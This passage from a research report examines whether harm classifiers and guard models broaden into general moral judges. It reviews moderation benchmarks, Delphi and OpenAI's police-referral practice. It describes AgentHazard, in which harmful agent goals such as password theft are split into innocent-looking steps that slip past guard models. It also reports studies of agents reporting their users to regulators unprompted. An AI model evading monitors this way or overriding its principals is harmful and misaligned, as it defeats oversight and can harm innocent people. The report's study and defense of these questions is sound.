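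The annotators may be part of the cause. When 857 American adults labelled posts about eight groups, they found more hate speech in posts about groups they considered competent. The trained annotators who had labelled the Gab posts disagreed more about groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent. These are correlations, and the classifier was not very accurate, but the pattern is hard to explain by saying that the classifier had broadened from hate speech to wrongdoing in general. Such broadening should mainly produce extra false positives, but this classifier produced both false positives and false negatives, and its errors varied with the group a post mentioned. Surface wording also remains a common explanation for such errors. Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, still describe most hate speech detectors as relying mainly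 on it.

### Harm divided into innocent steps

A general judge of wrongdoing should recognise a harmful plan even if it contains no alarming words. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,653 tasks for AI agents that operate computers. Each task splits a harmful goal, such as stealing passwords or installing a back door, into steps that look like ordinary debugging or maintenance. Four guard models read the first step, then the first two, and so on. The table gives the percentage of tasks they flagged.

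| Guard model | First step | First two steps | First three steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 4.1 | 11.6 | 22.0 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 2.3 | 5.3 | 11.5 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 1.4 | 3.6 | 9.5 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.9 | 3.5 | 10.3 | 16.2 |

The results in the first column don't count against the guard models, because a first step such as opening a log file is usually innocent. The results in the last column do, because even the best model missed 73% of the tasks when it could see every step. A narrow policy doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's misses, since its "Unethical Acts" category covers anything immoral. Its three sizes performed almost equally, which Feng and colleagues take to mean that the problem is the training data rather than the models' capacity. That is plausible, although even the largest size, at 8 billion parameters, is still small.

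A model could have a broad concept of wrongdoing and still fail to work out that several maintenance steps add up to a theft. The misses are therefore stronger evidence that the model isn't a competent general judge than that it lacks the concept. But a model that can't apply the concept to a disguised theft will mostly flag things that look like wrongdoing on the surface.

### Five policies for the same images

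The clearest tests with changed rules use images. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) built SafeEditBench, which pairs each unsafe image with a copy edited to remove the offending detail, for example by replacing a weapon with a camera. Every image comes with five policies, ranging from L1, which allows all the images, to L5, which bans even a kiss. 59% of the images violate L5.

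Piao and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model that takes images and text, on one policy at a time. The table shows accuracy for L1 and the F1 score for the other levels, both as percentages. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, so it is high only when both $P$ and $R$ are high.

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 21 | 37 | 71 | 70 |
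| Fine-tuned on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on L4 | 63 | 15 | 41 | 74 | 58 |
| Fine-tuned on L5 | 41 | 19 | 41 | 73 | 84 |

Piao and colleagues conclude that a model trained on an extreme policy fails on the others. The model trained on L1 does, but the explanation is trivial. L1 permits everything, so the correct answer in training was presumably always "safe", and the model could learn to give it without using the image or the rules. The evidence is much weaker for the model trained on L5, which gained 14 points on its own policy, lost 7 on L1 and changed little on the others.

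The untrained model's result on L1 is better evidence of built-in ideas of harm. The policy allowed every image, so "safe" was always the right answer, yet the model got only 47% right. QwenGuard-7B, a guard model for images, got 16%. Piao and colleagues suggest that the models' "inherent safety priors" conflict with the rules, and their L1 results support this best.

The other levels support it less well. A model that flagged every image would have a precision of 59% and a recall of 100% on L5, for an F1 of 74, higher than the untrained model's 70. A high score on L5 therefore doesn't prove that a model followed L5. Scores on L3 were low for every model, even though Piao and colleagues designed that policy to match mainstream norms, so built-in ideas of harm should have helped. The more likely explanation for the low scores is that few images violate L3, which makes a high F1 hard to reach.

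QwenGuard also shows a crude form of carry-over. Given a street scene and a three-option question about how many cars were approaching, it wrote a safety assessment of the scene. It averaged 36% on four general tests of image understanding, compared with 57% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Safety training had evidently damaged its other abilities, but it rated the street harmless, so it hadn't become more censorious.

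### Pairs of rules with opposite answers

A model can score well on F1 by flagging nearly everything, so *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stricter measure, the Policy Shift Score. Its test set, PolicyShiftBench, contains 265 images, 262 of which some policies allow and others block. For example, one policy permits nudity in medical images, while a family-safety policy blocks it everywhere. The score uses pairs of prompts with the same image and type of risk but opposite correct answers, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly.

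A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that tosses a coin for each prompt would score about 25. By contrast, a model that blocks everything gets an F1 of 67 on a test where half the images should be blocked.

| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B (guard model) | 59 | 3 |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B (guard model) | 51 | 4 |
| QwenGuard-7B (guard model) | 39 | 10 |
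| Llama Guard 4 (guard model) | 20 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (general) | 21 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (general) | 49 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 (general) | 58 | 46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (general) | 71 | 51 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B (Song and colleagues' guard model) | 77 | 72 |

The first four guard models scored far lower than random guessing would. Since their accuracy was close to 50%, such low scores mean that they nearly always gave the same answer to both prompts, so changing the rule hardly affected them. Even SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B, which Piao and colleagues had trained to adapt to different policies, scored only 4.

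If the four models were applying their own ideas of harm, those ideas had little in common. Judging by its accuracy and F1, GuardReasoner-VL-3B blocked most of the images, while Llama Guard 4 allowed most of them. Safety training can't fully explain the low scores, because the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored just 5. Larger general models did much better, so part of the problem is probably that small models are bad at applying long sets of rules.

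Song and colleagues improved a small model by training it on boundary pairs, which are two prompts with the same image and type of risk, one with a rule that blocks the image and one with a rule that allows it. Along with the usual training on correct answers, they added a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \max\bigl(0,\; m - [s(q^+) - s(q^-)]\bigr)$$

$s(q^+)$ is the model's score for "unsafe" under the blocking rule, $s(q^-)$ is its score under the allowing rule, and $m$ is the target gap between the two. If $m$ is 1 and both scores are 3, the penalty is 1, and raising both scores to 5 doesn't change it. The penalty disappears only when the scores are at least 1 apart. Because the image is the same in both cases, the model has to use the rules to separate the scores. Hard negatives work similarly, except that the rule stays fixed and the content changes.

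This stage of training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's F1 from 73 to 77. When Song and colleagues left out the penalty, the same stage lowered F1 from 73 to 59, so the extra examples alone made the model worse. The full method raised the Policy Shift Score on unfamiliar kinds of policy from 58 to 70, but lowered it on familiar ones from 83 to 74. The model still failed on more than a quarter of the pairs, and its accuracy was 78%, compared with 89% for people.

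### Bluesky's rules

A real platform's rules are longer and vaguer than those in a benchmark. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky according to its published policy. They tested two guard models, each alongside a related general model. They ran Llama Guard 4 twice, once with its own rules and once with Bluesky's. All figures are percentages.

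| Model and rules | Random posts flagged | Violations caught among posts Bluesky had moderated | Posts from verified organisations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own rules | 11.5 | 53 | 15.3 |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's rules | 7.5 | 61 | 4.5 |
| Llama 4, Bluesky's rules | 6.7 | 96 | 2.0 |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's rules | 34.2 | 97 | 7.3 |
| Mistral, Bluesky's rules | 9.7 | 96 | 1.6 |

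The annotators found violations in 2.7% of the random posts and in none of the organisations' posts. Giving Llama Guard Bluesky's rules cut its false alarms on organisations' posts by more than two thirds. But it still missed 39% of the violations among moderated posts, while the general model from the same family missed 4%. Llama Guard often passed insults, graphic images and non-explicit nudity, even though the rules define all three. The hazard list it was trained on has no category for rudeness, so it seems to have kept relying partly on that list. A general moral judge would be unlikely to overlook targeted insults. In this case, safety training appears to have made Llama Guard narrower than the general model.

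By contrast, Shieldstral, a guard model whose yes/no question an operator can change, caught nearly every violation but also flagged a third of random posts. These flags could reflect broad moral judgment, but some were on posts from news organisations, universities and government bodies, so it is at least as likely that the model was reacting to sensitive topics.

General models also flagged too much when they had only the names and short definitions of Bluesky's categories. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved their flagging rates. Markov and colleagues' human annotators had a similar problem when their instructions were imprecise. An operator can therefore narrow a general model considerably by writing a more detailed policy.

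Adding examples to the prompt helped less reliably. Across ten models, Majumdar and colleagues counted 523 harmless posts wrongly labelled "rude" when the prompt contained typical examples of each violation, and 1,247 when it contained the past violations most similar to the post under review. The safe examples came from organisations' accounts, so probably few of them resembled the post. The models may therefore have flagged harmless posts simply because they resembled past violations.

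Some disagreements between the models have no clear answer. One post said that "punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma 4 labelled it a threat and Qwen3.5 labelled it a political opinion, and each quoted a Bluesky rule in support. Two of the researchers compared the models' decisions in such cases and agreed only modestly about which was better. Apparent overreach can therefore be a reasonable reading of an ambiguous rule.

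### Do guard models skim the rules?

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, argue that failures of this kind occur because a guard model that reasons freely in writing before it answers tends to "skim policy text" and fall back on its earlier safety training. In their main test, they took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the list, so the correct answer became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built to accept new rules, switched to "safe" in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model, switched in 64%, and a version that reasons in writing switched in 82%.

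DynaGuard's result supports the idea that guard models don't tie their verdicts closely to particular rules. But the claim was about free written reasoning, and the model that reasoned in writing did best. The comparison may also make plain Qwen3-4B look better than it is, since its F1 was only 27% with the full list and it may tend to answer "safe".

When Li and colleagues deleted every rule, all three models answered "safe" almost every time, and their F1 scores dropped below 6%. This also counts against the idea that the models fall back on safety training, because a model that had learned a strong concept of harm should have kept flagging the worst conversations. However, many of the rules may have been specific to one business, in which case few conversations would have looked harmful without them.

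Oddly, DynaGuard kept flagging most conversations after the relevant rule was removed, but stopped when it had no rules at all. Perhaps the remaining rules partly covered the same conversations, or perhaps any list of prohibitions makes it flag more. Reordering the rules also lowered its accuracy on another test from 82% to 74%. If it were applying a fixed idea of harm, the order wouldn't matter, so it was using the list, though badly. The evidence that it skims the rules is therefore stronger than the evidence that it falls back on its safety training.

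Li and colleagues trained a guard model, LPG, on rule lists that changed from one example to the next. On a test that included shuffled lists and deleted rules, LPG got 72.2% right, barely more than DynaGuard's 71.8%.

### Moral breadth, surface cues or old rules

The results that most suggest moral breadth are the images that Qwen2.5-VL-7B flagged under a policy allowing everything and the one-third of random Bluesky posts that Shieldstral flagged, but neither is convincing. The images came from a collection of harmful images or were close copies of them, so a model could have reacted to their subject. None of these experiments tested whether a guard model with a threats-only policy flags wrongdoing that involves no threats, such as the pension fraud described earlier, while allowing innocent messages about pensions. The experiments can't rule out learned broadening, but they give little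 reason to think it is common.

Surface cues better explain the misses. Redwood's classifier missed a death described in romantic prose, and Qwen3Guard missed thefts described in the language of software maintenance. Limited reasoning ability probably contributed to both failures, and may also explain why small general models ignore policy changes nearly as often as guard models do.

Llama Guard's results on Bluesky are the clearest sign that a guard model can keep applying its training policy after being given a different one. This complicates the test for ordered broadening, in which flags should fall once the operator restores the old policy. DynaGuard still flagged 64% of conversations after the rule they had broken was removed. If an operator added a rule and later withdrew it, a model like this might keep producing many of the same flags, which an auditor could mistake for learned broadening.

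## How systems that give moral verdicts perform

A harm classifier that broadened into a general moral judge would be doing, unintentionally, a task that researchers have trained other systems to do. Those systems learned from labels about right and wrong in general, often far more labels than any threat classifier gets. Most are built on older models, so their performance doesn't show the limit of what a modern guard model could do, but their mistakes show what a broad judge has to get right.

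### Delphi

The best-known system that gives moral verdicts is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. It reads a short description of an action and returns a verdict such as "it's rude" or "it's wrong". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues built it from a language model with 11 billion parameters that had already learned to answer common-sense questions. They fine-tuned this model on 1.7 million moral judgments, mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, 2025).

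On examples held back from training, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time. Without labelled examples in their prompts, GPT-4 scored 79.5% and GPT-3 60.2%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models need explicit moral teaching. But GPT-3 rose to 82.8%, above GPT-4's score, when its prompt included some labelled examples. Part of Delphi's lead must therefore come from having learned how these particular annotators tend to answer.

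Delphi also needed few examples to learn. It reached 86.9% with 0.1% of the training examples, which is at most about 1,700 and roughly as many as the small Bangla filter learned from. The underlying model evidently already contained much of the relevant knowledge, and a few labels were enough to draw on it. This is the best reason Delphi gives to take learned broadening seriously, although its labels covered many kinds of everyday conduct, unlike those of a threat classifier.

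The verdicts can be sensitive to context. Delphi labels killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. It also labels throwing a metal ball dangerous and throwing a meatball rude, so its verdicts mix morality with safety and manners. Jiang and colleagues intended this mix. They agree with psychologists who, unlike Turiel, see no coherent distinction between moral rules and social conventions.

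Members of the public soon found worse problems. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts how visitors to the Delphi website easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and the site carried a disclaimer within days. Delphi also judged it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but wasteful to spend $15 billion. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, Delphi's developers acknowledged that it had trouble judging unlawful acts, such as running a red light because you are in a hurry.

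All of this is consistent with the 92.8% accuracy, because the test examples came from the same collections as the training examples, while many visitors were trying to get bad verdicts. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports more than four million queries from the public. Even if those queries had been no harder than the test examples, a 7.2% error rate would mean about 288,000 bad verdicts.

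The same paper describes adapting Delphi into a hate speech detector using only a few labelled examples. This turns a broad judge into a narrow classifier, whereas this report is about narrow classifiers becoming broad judges. The result suggests that moral knowledge helps a system recognise hate speech, but it doesn't show that learning to recognise hate speech gives a system moral knowledge.

Delphi's developers call it descriptive, meaning that it predicts what certain people would say rather than telling anyone what to do. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replies that a model that generates moral judgments can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms, since a moral judgment is a claim about how people ought to act. The objection seems right for a public website that answers "it's wrong", but it applies less to a threat score, which isn't a claim about how people ought to act until a moderator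 or police officer interprets it as one.

### Small changes to a story

Two of the collections behind Delphi are also benchmarks. One is ETHICS, which supplied the scenarios for testing the evaluation circuit described earlier. Its five parts cover commonsense morality, justice, virtue, deontology and utilitarianism. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, which introduced it, found that the language models of the time had a "promising but incomplete" ability to predict basic ethical judgments. *Evaluating Gender Bias of LLMs in Making Morality Judgements* (2024) left out the utilitarianism part because it is mainly about how pleasant a scenario is. A model could do well on that part by telling good events from bad ones, without judging anyone's conduct.

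The other is *Moral Stories* (2020), a set of 12,000 seven-sentence stories. Each gives a moral rule, a situation and a character's goal, followed by a moral and an immoral way of reaching the goal and the likely consequence of each. Classifiers that read only the action were right 84% of the time, and adding the rule, the situation and the consequences raised this to 99%. But the rule and the consequence often reveal the answer, so the gender-bias researchers removed both before using the stories.

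In *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, Fitzgerald (2024) tested one of these very accurate classifiers on a contrast set, a group of test cases made by slightly editing the originals. Some edits reversed the correct answer, and others should have made no difference.

| Edit | Correct answer | Cases | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 2,000 | 99.6 |
| Different names or genders | Unchanged | 324 | 100 |
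| An irrelevant, misleading or reversed rule | Unchanged | 333 | 98.2 |
| Wording that states or implies a verdict | Unchanged | 328 | 71.7 |
| A changed fact, all kinds | Reversed | 188 | 51.6 |
| A changed fact about the object involved | Reversed | 23 | 26.1 |

A classifier that repeated its old answers despite the changed facts would get nearly all of those cases wrong. An accuracy of 51.6% could mean that the classifier responded to about half the changes, but random guessing would produce the same figure. When the edit changed only an object, the classifier got 17 of 23 cases wrong. In one such story, a child gives her classmates cigarettes, which Fitzgerald changed to candy cigarettes.

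The loaded wording caused a different error. One example was "Sam behaves morally by shooting the man who took his parking space". Fitzgerald takes the classifier's response to such phrases as a sign that it has learned something about the meaning of "moral". But it may simply respond to words of approval and blame, as do most of the features that Liga and colleagues found with sparse autoencoders. The two explanations are hard to separate, but under either one, the writer of a description could change the classifier's verdict by choosing different words.

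Fitzgerald wrote most of the edits and decided the new answers alone, and some of the groups are tiny. The classifier is also a small model of an old type, and current models would surely detect more of the changes. The method can still test harm classifiers of any age. For example, a contrast set could include a threat and a nurse's transfer instructions that both contain the sentence "Tomorrow you leave in an ambulance", to test whether a classifier can tell them apart.

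### Moral language in different subjects

Some classifiers identify which moral concern a text expresses, such as loyalty or fairness, without saying who is right. In *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?*, Liscio, Araque and colleagues (2023) studied how such classifiers' knowledge of morality varies with the subject. Their roughly 35,000 tweets on seven subjects were labelled for ten moral elements and for "nonmoral". They trained seven copies of BERT, an early language model, each on six subjects and then on the seventh. They then tested each copy on its first six subjects. The table shows some of the F1 scores, as percentages.

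| Last subject in training | Black Lives Matter | 2016 election | Hurricane Sandy | Baltimore protests | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Lives Matter | – | 75.5 | 64.9 | 49.9 | 12.8 |
| Hurricane Sandy | 88.0 | 72.1 | – | 51.6 | 12.7 |
| Baltimore protests | 71.6 | 56.2 | 52.7 | – | 10.7 |
| Hate speech | 64.5 | 37.9 | 37.1 | 31.7 | – |

Each copy was trained on the other subjects earlier, so a low score partly reflects forgetting during the last stage of training. The copy trained last on hate speech did worst on every other subject, which is the opposite of what we would expect if learning about hate speech improved a model's moral judgment in general.

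Much of this is due to the labels. Annotators marked 4,509 of the hate-speech tweets as nonmoral and only four as expressing fairness, so the last stage mostly taught the model to answer "nonmoral". The result is therefore only weak evidence against learned broadening. A classifier trained to separate hate speech from other text would have received very different labels for the same tweets.

Liscio and colleagues also measured how strongly each word pushed a classifier towards each label, by comparing its output with and without the word. "Treason" was a strong sign of betrayal in the Black Lives Matter tweets (24.6 standard deviations above the average word) but a weak one in the All Lives Matter tweets (2.6). "Embarrassing" strongly suggested degradation in tweets about the Baltimore protests and had almost no effect in those about the hurricane. Words such as "equality" had similar effects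 across related subjects. The more the effects of words differed between two subjects, the worse a classifier trained on one did on the other, with a correlation of −0.79. A developer could use the same comparison to predict where a classifier trained on one platform would fail on another, although it did not work for the two subjects with the most lopsided labels.

General language models handle changes of subject better. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a prompt alone could replace fine-tuning. They gathered 16 datasets based on four theories of morals and values, covering tweets, news, arguments, ethnographic records and psychologists' questionnaires. They then compared a prompted GPT-4o-mini with fine-tuned models, including copies of GPT-4o-mini trained on up to 30,000 examples.

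A fine-tuned model was still the best on the kinds of text used in training. On four new datasets with five moral foundations each, the prompted model came first in 12 of 20 cases. Fine-tuning on 50 or 300 examples often made GPT-4o-mini worse on new text. Fine-tuning on 3,000 examples improved it on care, authority and fairness but made it worse on loyalty and sanctity. So a general model can already recognise a broad range of moral concerns, and a little narrow training is more likely to damage that ability than to extend it. This fits the Bluesky results, where Llama Guard missed far more violations than a related general model.

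Asking the model about all five foundations at once worked much better than asking about each separately. On Reddit comments, the F1 score for authority rose from 0.21 to 0.43 and the score for sanctity from 0.14 to 0.38. Further tests suggested that the answers about some foundations help the model with the others. Adding definitions to the prompt or asking for reasons first brought no significant gain on these datasets. Guard models might also benefit from considering several categories at once. A model asked only "Is this a threat?" has no other category for a confession of fraud, but it would have one if it could also choose "insult" or "other wrongdoing".

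Chen and colleagues deliberately limited their tool to scoring whether a moral concern is relevant and left the judging to people. They warn against using it to judge individuals by what they write, and consider its results more reliable for large collections of texts than for single ones. Recognising that a message is about loyalty is much easier than deciding whether the writer was disloyal.

### What a yes-or-no label discards

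All of these accuracy figures depend on each case having a correct answer. The ratings in *PLURIHARMS*, where 100 people judged the same 150 chatbot prompts, show how much disagreement a single correct answer leaves out. Li and colleagues used 50 of the prompts to test how well AI systems could predict the ratings. The errors below are average distances from people's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

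| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| WildGuard's yes-or-no label | 0.403 |
| Random baseline | 0.386 |
| WildGuard's probability | 0.364 |
| GPT-4.1, no examples | 0.263 |
| GPT-4.1, shown average ratings of other prompts | 0.254 |
| GPT-4.1, shown the same person's ratings of other prompts | 0.196 |

The guard model's label did worse than chance, and its probability did slightly better. This is a hard test because Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often records in cases of self-harm. On ordinary traffic, where nearly everything is plainly harmless, a yes-or-no label would score far better.

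A "harmful" label doesn't show how harmful people think a prompt is or whether they agree. As an invented example, suppose 100 people all rate one prompt at 60 out of 100, while for a second prompt, 60 people give 100 and 40 give 0. Both prompts average 60. If a classifier labels both "harmful", which counts as 100, it is off by an average of 40 points on each. A score of 60 has no error on the first prompt but an average error of 48 on the second. A score can therefore show how harmful people think a prompt is when they agree, but not whether they agree. On the second prompt, no single answer has an average error below 40, so only separate predictions for each person could do better.

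That is roughly what happened with GPT-4.1, whose error fell by 23% when it saw a person's own ratings instead of averages. Some of this gain may come from learning that one person gives higher numbers than another, which isn't a moral disagreement. The rest would reflect moral disagreement, which is a problem for any general moral judge. A policy on threats can settle a disputed case by stipulating, for example, that jokes don't count, but nobody has written a policy that would do this for morality as a whole.

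A system fitted to these ratings would also judge some kinds of harm better than others. The raters gave higher ratings to prompts involving harm to children, self-harm or crime than to those involving psychological or social harm, so the system would be better prepared to judge violence than betrayal.

### Verdicts and reasons

In their AAAI-26 paper *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that researchers studying language models' moral competence have been measuring the wrong thing. They surveyed 69 such studies published since 2020. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference standard. Only 33 asked for justifications, and only three checked whether a model could detect that it needed more information.

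They also object to what they call moral packaging. Whoever writes a test scenario has usually picked out the facts that matter and left out the rest, so the model doesn't have to find them. They found only one study that gave models a raw stream of information. Harm classifiers work with unpackaged text all the time. The guard models that missed thefts hidden among maintenance steps failed to pick out the facts that mattered, and good results on Moral Stories would not have predicted that failure.

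Snoswell and colleagues want tests to use raw information, assess the quality of a model's reasoning, and check whether its judgments are consistent and reasonable. They point out that reasonable people can disagree, so there is often no single correct verdict to match. Fitzgerald's results give another reason for such tests, since a classifier with 99.6% accuracy missed facts that decided the case.

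There are good arguments against judging a model by the reasons it gives. Those reasons may not be what produced its verdict, so a persuasive justification can hide a bad process. Someone must also decide which reasons are good, and that person's moral views then replace the annotators'. And a platform that checks millions of messages a day needs verdicts, because it has to leave each message up or take it down. Reasons seem most useful while developers are testing a system. For a classifier that returns only a score, the closest substitute is checking whether it scores matched cases consistently.

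### From verdict to action

Snoswell and colleagues write that a language model's understanding of moral concepts doesn't predict whether its behaviour conforms to them. For example, the models trained on insecure code gave harmful answers while likening themselves to a well-behaved AI. The gap between judgement and behaviour matters more now that many language models work as agents that can send emails and change files.

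An agent can act on a moral verdict by reporting its own user or employer. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (November 2025) tested this with staged cases in which agents with access to tools came across evidence of misconduct while working on an assigned task. It recorded whether the agents disclosed the misconduct to outsiders, such as a regulator, without being told to.

Reporting rates varied widely between model families. Agents reported less often when their task was more complex, and when they had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow. A line in the instructions encouraging them to act morally raised the rate substantially.

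None of these changes makes fraud any better or worse, so agents evidently don't report purely because of a verdict on the misconduct. Reporting also depends on what else the agent has to do and what its instructions emphasise, so an operator could cause or prevent it without meaning to. The effect of instructions also makes it harder to tell learned behaviour from ordered behaviour. A company that tells its agent to "act with integrity" has in some sense asked for moral judgment, but probably didn't expect the agent to write to the tax office.

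### Should a system act on its own judgment?

One argument for allowing it is that developers can't foresee everything. Snoswell and colleagues argue that an agent will have to reason about ethics on the spot unless developers confine it so tightly that they can settle every ethical question in advance. An agent may also be the only one to read all of a company's records. If it never speaks up, a dishonest manager can give it work that an honest accountant would refuse to do. Staying silent is also a choice, and it sometimes gets people hurt.

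The case against letting an agent report people to the authorities rests largely on base rates. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 files, of which 50 contain evidence of real fraud, and judges both kinds of file with Delphi's 92.8% accuracy. It would report about 46 of the frauds and about 7,200 innocent files, so fewer than 1% of its reports would be right. For half its reports to be right, it could wrongly report no more than about one innocent file in 2,150. Delphi's accuracy on everyday situations is only a stand-in, and a modern agent reading accounts may do much better. But nobody should let an agent make such reports without measuring its false alarms on realistic records, most of them innocent.

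Human whistleblowers make mistakes too, and a single report only starts an investigation. But thousands of false reports would make the real cases hard to find, and an investigation can itself ruin an innocent person's career. Copies of one model would also tend to make the same mistake at every company that used them, while human employees make more varied mistakes.

An agent also sees only part of the situation. The suspicious transfer may be a test by the auditors, or the company's lawyers may already know about it. Someone could plant a document for the agent to find in order to harm a rival, and Fitzgerald's loaded sentences suggest how a slanted description might help. When a company refers a user to the police, someone can at least answer for the decision.

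Separating the possible actions resolves much of the disagreement. Telling the user "these invoices look false" does little damage if the agent is wrong, but achieves nothing if the user forged them. Declining to continue causes the user some delay. Passing the matter to a named person inside the company, who reads the files before anything else happens, covers many of the cases in which the user is the culprit. Contacting the police or the press is hard to undo. The evidence so far supports letting agents take the first three steps, but reporting rates depend too much on incidental details of the setup to justify letting agents contact the police or the press on their own.

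## Harm detection in chatbots, schools and online platforms

Companies that run chatbots already report some users to the police, although employees, not the chatbot, decide when. Schools and social networks also act on what harm classifiers flag. These systems show how classifiers behave outside the laboratory, but most of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies' statements or news reports about cases that went wrong.

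### From a flag to a police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for possible violence on ChatGPT. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools scan users' writing and behavior. Trained staff then read flagged conversations along with the surrounding messages and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, send the case for closer review, or decide that the user has broken the rules. For serious violations, OpenAI bans the user, closes their other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

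A small number of cases go on to an in-depth investigation that uses structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts advise on the difficult ones. If OpenAI finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, it notifies the police.

On this account, a classifier's flag only selects a conversation for someone to read. OpenAI explains that automated systems may detect signs of concern without fully capturing intent or nuance. It is less clear how many flagged conversations people read. The April 2026 description presents human assessment as the normal next step after a flag. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated six days later, says only that staff "may review flagged content".

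OpenAI's rules also cover more than violence, including harassment, illicit activity and the destruction of property. If its systems flagged a confession of fraud, that wouldn't show that a threat classifier had generalized beyond threats, because a different classifier might have been trained to detect fraud. To tell, an outsider would need to know which classifier raised the flag and what OpenAI had trained it to detect.

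### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025. Staff then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned it but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral required. Some employees had considered alerting Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Osman (2026).

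As far as outsiders can tell, the automated detection worked. It flagged an account that staff agreed had broken the rules, and people decided against a referral under OpenAI's standard. Nothing in this record suggests learned broadening. OpenAI's separate system for catching returning users made an ordinary error when it missed the shooter's second account, which the company found only after her name became public.

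It is harder to say whether the staff made the wrong decision given what they knew in June 2025. The eight deaths do not settle this, because a fair assessment would require knowing how many other banned accounts had looked just as alarming but were not followed by violence. OpenAI has not published that number.

The standard has since changed. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, quotes the old threshold as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary wrote that the criteria had become more flexible because a user may be dangerous without ever mentioning a target, means or time. The new criteria keep the words "imminent" and "credible", but staff can now apply them when a user has revealed less. Under these criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

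This is ordered broadening, and it affects what OpenAI does with a flag without requiring a change to the classifier. O'Leary separately promised to reassess the automated systems' thresholds from time to time, which could also change how many conversations they flag.

The new criteria may be only partly a response to the shooting. In a letter dated 26 February, O'Leary wrote that work with outside experts on the criteria began "several months ago". If OpenAI was already using looser criteria by the time of the shooting, it had apparently not applied them to old cases.

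Canadian ministers then threatened to legislate if OpenAI didn't change its protocols, The Logic reported. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, also wanted the company to recheck every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Solomon later said that OpenAI would review old cases under the new standard, but a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). Such a review could lead to police reports about conversations that OpenAI's staff had already read and decided not to refer.

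Even regulators have had trouble obtaining the evidence. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the case, and that the company asked a court to review the order. Geist argues for more transparency instead of more reporting to the police. Transparency would be useful whichever policy OpenAI adopted, since outsiders cannot tell whether extra referrals prevent violence without figures.

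### Two hundred referrals and wider rules

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) that the company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations or files in the first half of 2026, and 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child abuse material, but it does not list violence referrals.

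The evidence for ordered broadening is therefore incomplete. O'Leary's letter documents the change in the standard, but without an earlier figure for referrals, we can't tell whether they rose after it.

OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. In one, a Brazilian farmer allegedly used ChatGPT for two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, so the arrest was probably around 20 June. If so, the referral can't be one of the 200 made from July to September.

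The farmer's lawyer denies that the farmer is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators lack evidence that could show whether he was making plans or, for instance, answering questions in a role-play. OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to read messages in context, and investigators need the same context to check the reviewers' decision.

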